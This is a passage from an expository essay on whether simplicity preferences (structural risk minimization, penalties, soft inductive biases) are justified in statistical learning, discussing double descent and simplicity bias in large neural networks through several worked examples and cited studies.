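Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, ask whether the penalty helps when the truth is complex. They consider two families of models, a simple one with a lower VC dimension and a complex one with a higher VC dimension, neither of which contains the other. In the simple world, a member of the simple family generates the data, with a little noise, and in the complex world, a member of the complex family does. They calculate how large a sample is enough to make it likely that an investigator will select a model from the right family, with and without the penalty.

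With enough data, the investigator finds the right family in either world by either method. The penalty reduces the sample size that the guarantee requires in the simple world but increases it in the complex world, where an investigator with a small sample tends to choose a simple model that is wrong. The paper concludes that the razor "can both favor and hamper learning".

Suppose that, in the example with a hundred classes, the best rule in class 50 has a true error 0.03 lower than the best in class 1. With 10,000 items, the penalty for class 50 is about 0.047 higher, so an investigator using SRM will usually choose a rule from class 1 even though class 50 contains a better one. Penalties are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the difference in penalties doesn't fall below 0.03 until the sample reaches about 24,100 items.

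Their calculation assumes that the investigator knows how much better one family's best model is than the other's, but not which family's is better. They acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic in some cases, and use it to find out what a learner could achieve. Sterkenburg also thinks they go too far in saying that the penalty "provably slows down" learning in the complex world. They compare sample sizes that are sufficient for success, and the method with the larger sufficient size may still succeed with as little data as the other.

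He accepts their general lesson that the penalty helps more when the list suits the world. But he replies that the gain and the loss are unequal, so using the penalty can be a good policy for someone who doesn't know which world they are in. The two analyses also have different goals. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues ask whether the investigator selects the right family, and Sterkenburg asks how accurate the selected rule is. In the example above, the investigator selects the wrong class until they have about 24,100 items, but this lowers accuracy by only 0.03. That mistake matters more to someone who wants to understand what generates the data than to someone who wants to count fish, just as the choice between AIC and BIC depends on the investigator's goal.

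### Whose order of simplicity?

Norton holds that simplicity only stands in for facts about the subject, which leads to an objection about where the list of families comes from. In curve fitting he finds three such facts: how the errors arise, which kinds of function suit the processes involved, and which order of families puts the stronger or more probable processes first. For example, the height of the sea at a port is roughly a sum of waves whose periods depend on the motions of the Moon and Sun. Someone who knows this astronomy will therefore fit one wave, then two, then three, and will predict next month's tides far better than someone who fits polynomials of rising degree.

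The guarantees of SRM can't determine the order of the classes either. Suppose an investigator is using rules that divide a graph along a curve, and the first class contains all the curves of the form y = constant. Adding (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to every curve in every class gives a new list that begins with cubics. Each new class has the same VC dimension as the old one, so every figure in the guarantees stays the same. An investigator who follows SRM with the new list will prefer wavy cubics to flat lines. Sterkenburg grants that the theory gives no reason to prefer linear hypotheses to quadratic ones in general, because an investigator could have divided the same large set differently.

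But he says an order can be useful even if it doesn't match the facts. SRM converges whatever the order, and in the example of 100 classes the investigator risks little by using an order that turns out wrong. As Grünwald argued about simple models, choosing small classes for small samples can be clever even if nobody thinks the best rule lies in a small class.

Norton and Sterkenburg both seem to be right, but about different questions. The theorems support dividing a large set of hypotheses into classes before seeing the data and requiring stronger evidence before moving to classes of higher capacity. Following that advice does not require believing that the world is simple. But the theorems do not support trying constants before cubics, and an investigator who expects one of the favorable cases in the table needs a reason to think the early classes contain a good hypothesis. For tides that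 reason comes from astronomy, as Norton says. Sterkenburg concedes that part of the benefit depends on such knowledge, since the guarantees are stronger when the list of classes suits the domain.

### Does a good method need the penalty?

Sterkenburg's second argument has the same form as his first. To have SRM's guarantees for a complex set, an investigator must trade fit for simplicity. Investigators should want those guarantees, so they should make the trade. He admits he hasn't fully proved the first premise. His theorem shows that minimising sample error alone fails on sets of infinite capacity, but it doesn't show that every successful method must resemble SRM. He finds it hard to imagine one that doesn't, though he mentions cross-validation as a possible exception. In cross-validation, the investigator repeatedly hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest, but mathematicians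 understand this method's guarantees less well than SRM's.

A simpler relative of cross-validation already casts doubt on the premise. Suppose the investigator with 10,000 items and 100 classes sets half the items aside. The investigator uses the other 5,000 to find the rule with the lowest sample error in each class, then chooses whichever of these 100 candidates makes the fewest errors on the items set aside. Those items are fresh data for every candidate, so with 95% confidence the error on them is within 0.029 of the true error for all 100 at once. The true error of the chosen rule is therefore at most 0.058 higher than that of the best candidate. By the fundamental theorem, the candidate from the class containing the best rule is close to that rule, with a margin about 1.4 times as large as before because it comes from half the data.

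This investigator gets a guarantee of much the same kind as SRM's without calculating a penalty or preferring any class to another. The investigator still needs the list of limited classes, since without it there would be no reason to trust the candidates, but gives up fit for simplicity only when the simpler candidate predicts the fresh data better. Sterkenburg suggests that if cross-validation behaved very much like SRM, he could weaken his conclusion to say that investigators should proceed "as if" they were trading fit for simplicity.

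## Do very large models show that starting simple is out of date?

Investigators who rely on AIC, structural risk minimization or the efficiency theorem add complexity only when the data justify it. Some of the most successful predictive models of recent years seem to break this rule. They have far more adjustable constants than data points and can fit the data exactly, noise included, yet they predict new cases well. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) conclude, partly from such results, that simplicity is not a universal guide to scientific progress. The fifteen authors include Grünwald, who had defended simple models for small samples.

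Their examples include AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and combining rival climate models into one forecast. In the Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham’s razor* (2025), Dubova says that "relying on parsimony alone as our guiding principle limits what we can learn".

The philosopher Eric Winsberg goes further in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*. He thinks no simple set of laws leads from a protein's sequence to its shape, because the shape depends on many forces between individual atoms, all acting at about the same scale. Newton, by contrast, could predict a planet's orbit without tracking its atoms. AlphaFold does show that accurate prediction is possible without first finding a simple theory. This matters more for the arguments from AIC and learning theory, which are about prediction,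 than for Kelly's theorem, which is not.

### Few parts or few possibilities

Dubova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of simplicity. A model is simple by constraints if it can fit only a few patterns of data, and simple by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes, variables or mechanisms. "This new drug has no effect" is simpler by constraints than "this drug has some effect", which allows benefit or harm of any size. Noam Chomsky's theory that a small set of rules underlies all human languages is simple by components.

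Simplicity by components and simplicity by constraints usually go together, because an extra variable in an equation normally brings an adjustable constant with it. But a theory with many components can still be tightly constrained if those components are fixed. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex by components and simple by constraints. Schulte's hidden particle was similar, because adding it allowed the conservation laws to rule out more reactions. The rule based on sin(αx) is the opposite case, because it has only one constant but can fit any number of points.

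VC dimension measures a model's simplicity by how tightly it is constrained, not by its size. A large but tightly constrained model would therefore pose no problem for learning theory. But the very large models in question can fit even random labels, so they are not tightly constrained.

### Why the error can fall twice

Statisticians long expected prediction error to fall as a growing model captures real patterns, then rise once it starts fitting noise. In double descent, the error falls again as the model grows further. Dubova and colleagues illustrate this with polynomials fitted to noisy data from a cubic function. A cubic predicts well, a polynomial of degree 20 predicts badly, and one of degree 1,000 predicts well.

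A linear example in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) makes the cause easier to see. In this version, a quantity y is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a laboratory has many cheap instruments. Each instrument shows y plus its own independent normal error, also with variance 1. An experimenter knows the true y in 20 past cases. She gives each instrument a weight and predicts y by adding up the weighted readings. She chooses the weights that best fit the past cases, and if several sets fit equally well, she takes the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

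With d instruments, where d is at most 18, the average squared error on new cases is 19/((d + 1)(19 − d)). The figures for more than 20 instruments are approximate. Always guessing 0 would give an error of 1.

| Instruments | Exact fits to the 20 past cases | Average squared error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.53 |
| 9 | none | 0.19 |
| 18 | none | 1.0 |
| 20 | one | infinite |
| 22 | infinitely many | 0.9 |
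| 40 | infinitely many | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | infinitely many | 0.004 |

1. Up to nine instruments, adding another helps because the independent errors partly cancel.
2. After that, the weights increasingly fit the errors in the past readings. With 20 instruments there are as many weights as cases, so only one set fits exactly. It has to reproduce every accident in the data, which often takes large positive and negative weights, and these magnify the errors in new readings. The average is infinite because the weights are occasionally enormous.
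3. With more than 20 instruments, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly, and the experimenter takes the smallest. Adding an instrument can never force her to use larger weights, because she could give the new one a weight of zero.
4. With 1,000 instruments, the weights are small and nearly equal. Her prediction is close to the plain average of the readings, in which the errors almost cancel.

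She doesn't have to ask for small weights. People usually train such models by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In this example, gradient descent that starts with every weight at zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest weights overall. Researchers call a preference like this, which nobody specified, implicit regularization.

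### From a curiosity to a theory

Wilson says that Manfred Opper and colleagues had described double descent by 1989. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made it widely known in 2019. A study published the next year found it in large neural networks, which are programs that pass their input through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights.

In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, using 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. In one version they replaced every label with a random one, so the best possible prediction gave each category a probability of 10%. They scored predictions by the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so the best achievable score was ln 10, or about 2.303.

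Near the width at which the networks first fitted all the labels, a single network scored 8.659 on average, which is as bad as giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800 each time. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged the predictions of many networks, sampled roughly according to their Bayesian posterior probabilities, the score was 2.303. This suggests that much of the peak comes from using only one of the networks that fit. But the sampling also favoured small weights, so averaging wasn't the only difference. With random labels, averaging 16 ordinary trained networks was not enough to remove the rise in the score. With only 20% of the labels random, averaging 32 or more did remove the rise in classification error between two widths near the peak.

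Mathematicians can derive the whole double descent curve for linear regression and some related models, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a complete theory as elusive. Double descent doesn't contradict the VC bounds, which limit the worst case. It also doesn't always appear. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025), a study of models that predict the time until an event such as death, finds that whether it appears depends on how one scores errors as well as on the model's capacity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against concluding that larger models always predict better.

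Scientists have reported some examples of the second descent. *NeuralDock* describes a network with 46 million parameters, trained on about 2,000 data points, that predicts how strongly small molecules bind to proteins. The paper attributes the network's accuracy to the second descent. But *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* reports only a few such cases in drug discovery.

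### A preference within the set

Wilson responds to the challenge by arguing that investigators now apply simplicity when choosing among hypotheses, rather than when deciding which ones to allow. They can allow a very flexible set if they also have what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for some hypotheses that doesn't exclude the rest.

Suppose an investigator fits a polynomial of degree 15, with coefficients w₀ to w₁₅, by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for each power j, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on x and 32,768 on x¹⁵. When the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is nearly straight, and the fit uses higher powers only as the data require them. Wilson compared this method with ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and 15 on three problems. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as both at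 every sample size.

An investigator who uses this method still starts simple, in effect, though every hypothesis is available from the first reading. Wilson supports the approach with a theorem close to the one behind SRM, except that the weights go to single hypotheses instead of classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every hypothesis is at most

sample error + √((ln(1/weight) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

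where n is the sample size. Suppose a hypothesis with a description of K bits has weight 1/2ᴷ. With 50,000 items and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.083 for a network that one can compress to 1,000 bits, and 0.26 for one that takes 10,000 bits. The number of parameters does not matter except through the length of the description. Wilson reports that researchers have used a bound of this general kind to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

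Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think that replies of this sort leave a gap. The classical theorems connect accurate prediction with the simplicity of a whole set of hypotheses. The newer explanations rely on features of a single hypothesis, such as small weights or a short description, which are also called simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that no theorem connects these features with accurate prediction, and that calling them simplicity hides a substantive assumption.

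Wilson's theorem doesn't supply the missing connection, because it faces the same objection as Blumer and colleagues' theorem. Someone who gave a weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ in advance to a network with no short description would get the same 0.083. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects small weights in a network with short programs, but it states that the connection depends on the programming language, which was also a problem for Solomonoff's prior.

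Part of Wilson's reply still holds despite this objection. If a network fits its sample and has a short description in a code chosen beforehand, its guarantee holds whether or not the world is simple. A network that has memorised random labels will be hard to compress, so its bound will be too loose to mislead anyone. Investigators rely on the assumption about the world when they expect to find a short description that fits.

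### Weakening the preference

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested whether neural networks favour simple functions and whether this helps them. The researchers began with functions that take seven binary digits and return a single binary digit. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. They measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv score, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear when reading the string from left to right. A string that keeps repeating 01 scores lower than a string of coin tosses.

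They first gave a network random weights 100 million times, without training it, and recorded the function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. This bias was weaker when they drew the weights from a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1.

Then they trained both kinds of network until the outputs were correct for 64 of the inputs, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions give the correct outputs for any 64 inputs, and a learner that chose among these functions at random did no better than chance on the rest. When the target function was simple, the networks with the stronger bias toward simple functions made far fewer mistakes. This advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and all the networks did poorly on very complex targets.

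Even in the network with the weaker preference for simplicity, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Complex functions still got most of the total probability, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, while the probability of each function fell more slowly. In the standard network, the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit, so simple and complex functions get similar shares of the total.

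Widening the initial weights may have changed more than the networks' preference for simplicity. However, Mingard and colleagues could predict the main results with Bayes's theorem, using only how often untrained networks produced functions of each complexity and how well such functions could fit the data. In their tests with photographs and handwritten digits, wider initial weights again led to more errors. For the digits, the increase was smaller when they randomised a quarter or half of the labels.

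### An assumption about the targets

According to these experiments, the networks succeed because their preference matches the targets. Mingard and colleagues accept the no-free-lunch theorems, but infer from the networks' success in many sciences that this preference must reflect "something deep about the structure of the natural world".

Like Einstein's appeal to the past success of simple laws, this argument is weak if the problems solved so far are a poor sample. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give evidence that the sample is poor in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* They searched for the activation function that gave the best predictions on each of more than 20 datasets. An activation function is the rule by which each unit in a network turns its input into an output.

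For sorting images into categories, the search found little improvement on the standard functions. But when networks had to predict a category's number on a continuous scale, for example 7 for a handwritten seven, those with new activation functions did better on the same images and correct answers, and the more complex ones were more accurate. On 16 tables of real-world data, networks with the new functions matched decision trees, which predict by applying a series of tests to the data and had done better than ordinary networks. A small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and a preference for smooth functions makes such jumps hard to learn.

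The laboratory instruments show the same dependence. Suppose the first instrument is perfectly accurate and the other 999 measure unrelated quantities, all with variance 1. An experimenter who uses all 1,000 and chooses the smallest weights that fit will match the 20 past cases exactly, but her average squared error on new cases will be 1 − 20/1,000 = 0.98, hardly better than if she always guessed 0. This is because choosing small weights spreads the weight over instruments that have nothing to do with y. An experimenter who uses as few instruments as possible will find that the first one alone fits every past case, and she will make no errors on new ones.

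In the first laboratory every instrument measures y, so small weights are the better choice, while in the second, using few instruments is better. Both preferences count as simplicity, so an appeal to simplicity can't settle which to adopt, though knowledge of the instruments can. The reply therefore explains how large models can predict well, but it doesn't show that a preference for simple functions helps whatever the world is like, as a methodological justification would need to.

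### When each kind of model pays

Large models don't always predict better than simple ones. Dubova and colleagues find "little evidence" that complex models do better than models with a few important variables at predicting whether offenders will reoffend or how fragile families will fare. In *Global cycling of dissolved organic carbon between seawater and sediments*, two kinds of neural network predicted less accurately as the number of hyperparameters (settings the modeller chooses) increased.

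Dubova and colleagues conclude that simple models are useful when scientists have reliable grounds for leaving things out. Simple models can also be easier to use under pressure, as with the decision trees that have helped doctors decide which accident victims to treat first. Complex models are useful when scientists know too little to simplify safely, or know that context matters. For example, the price of a LEGO set can seem to rise with the minimum age on the box, fall with it or have no relation to it, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces.

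Dubova and colleagues also propose reversing the usual order, by fitting a complex model first and then compressing it into a simple one. Psychologists did this with about 40 million decisions people had made about moral dilemmas. They used a machine learning model to find patterns in the decisions and then to improve simpler theories of moral judgment. Dubova and colleagues report that simple models made this way can be as accurate as the complex originals, and better than simple models fitted directly to the data.

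This is a real alternative to starting simple, and the convergence results give no reason to reject it. It also avoids some of the retractions that Kelly counts, if the investigator uses the complex model only for prediction and doesn't adopt it as the answer. But it needs either data that can expose the structure or a preference that suits that structure. The chemist with three readings of an impurity has neither. She could fit a polynomial of degree 1,000 and choose the smallest coefficients, but the level it predicted for month ten would depend almost entirely on how she chose to measure the coefficients' size.
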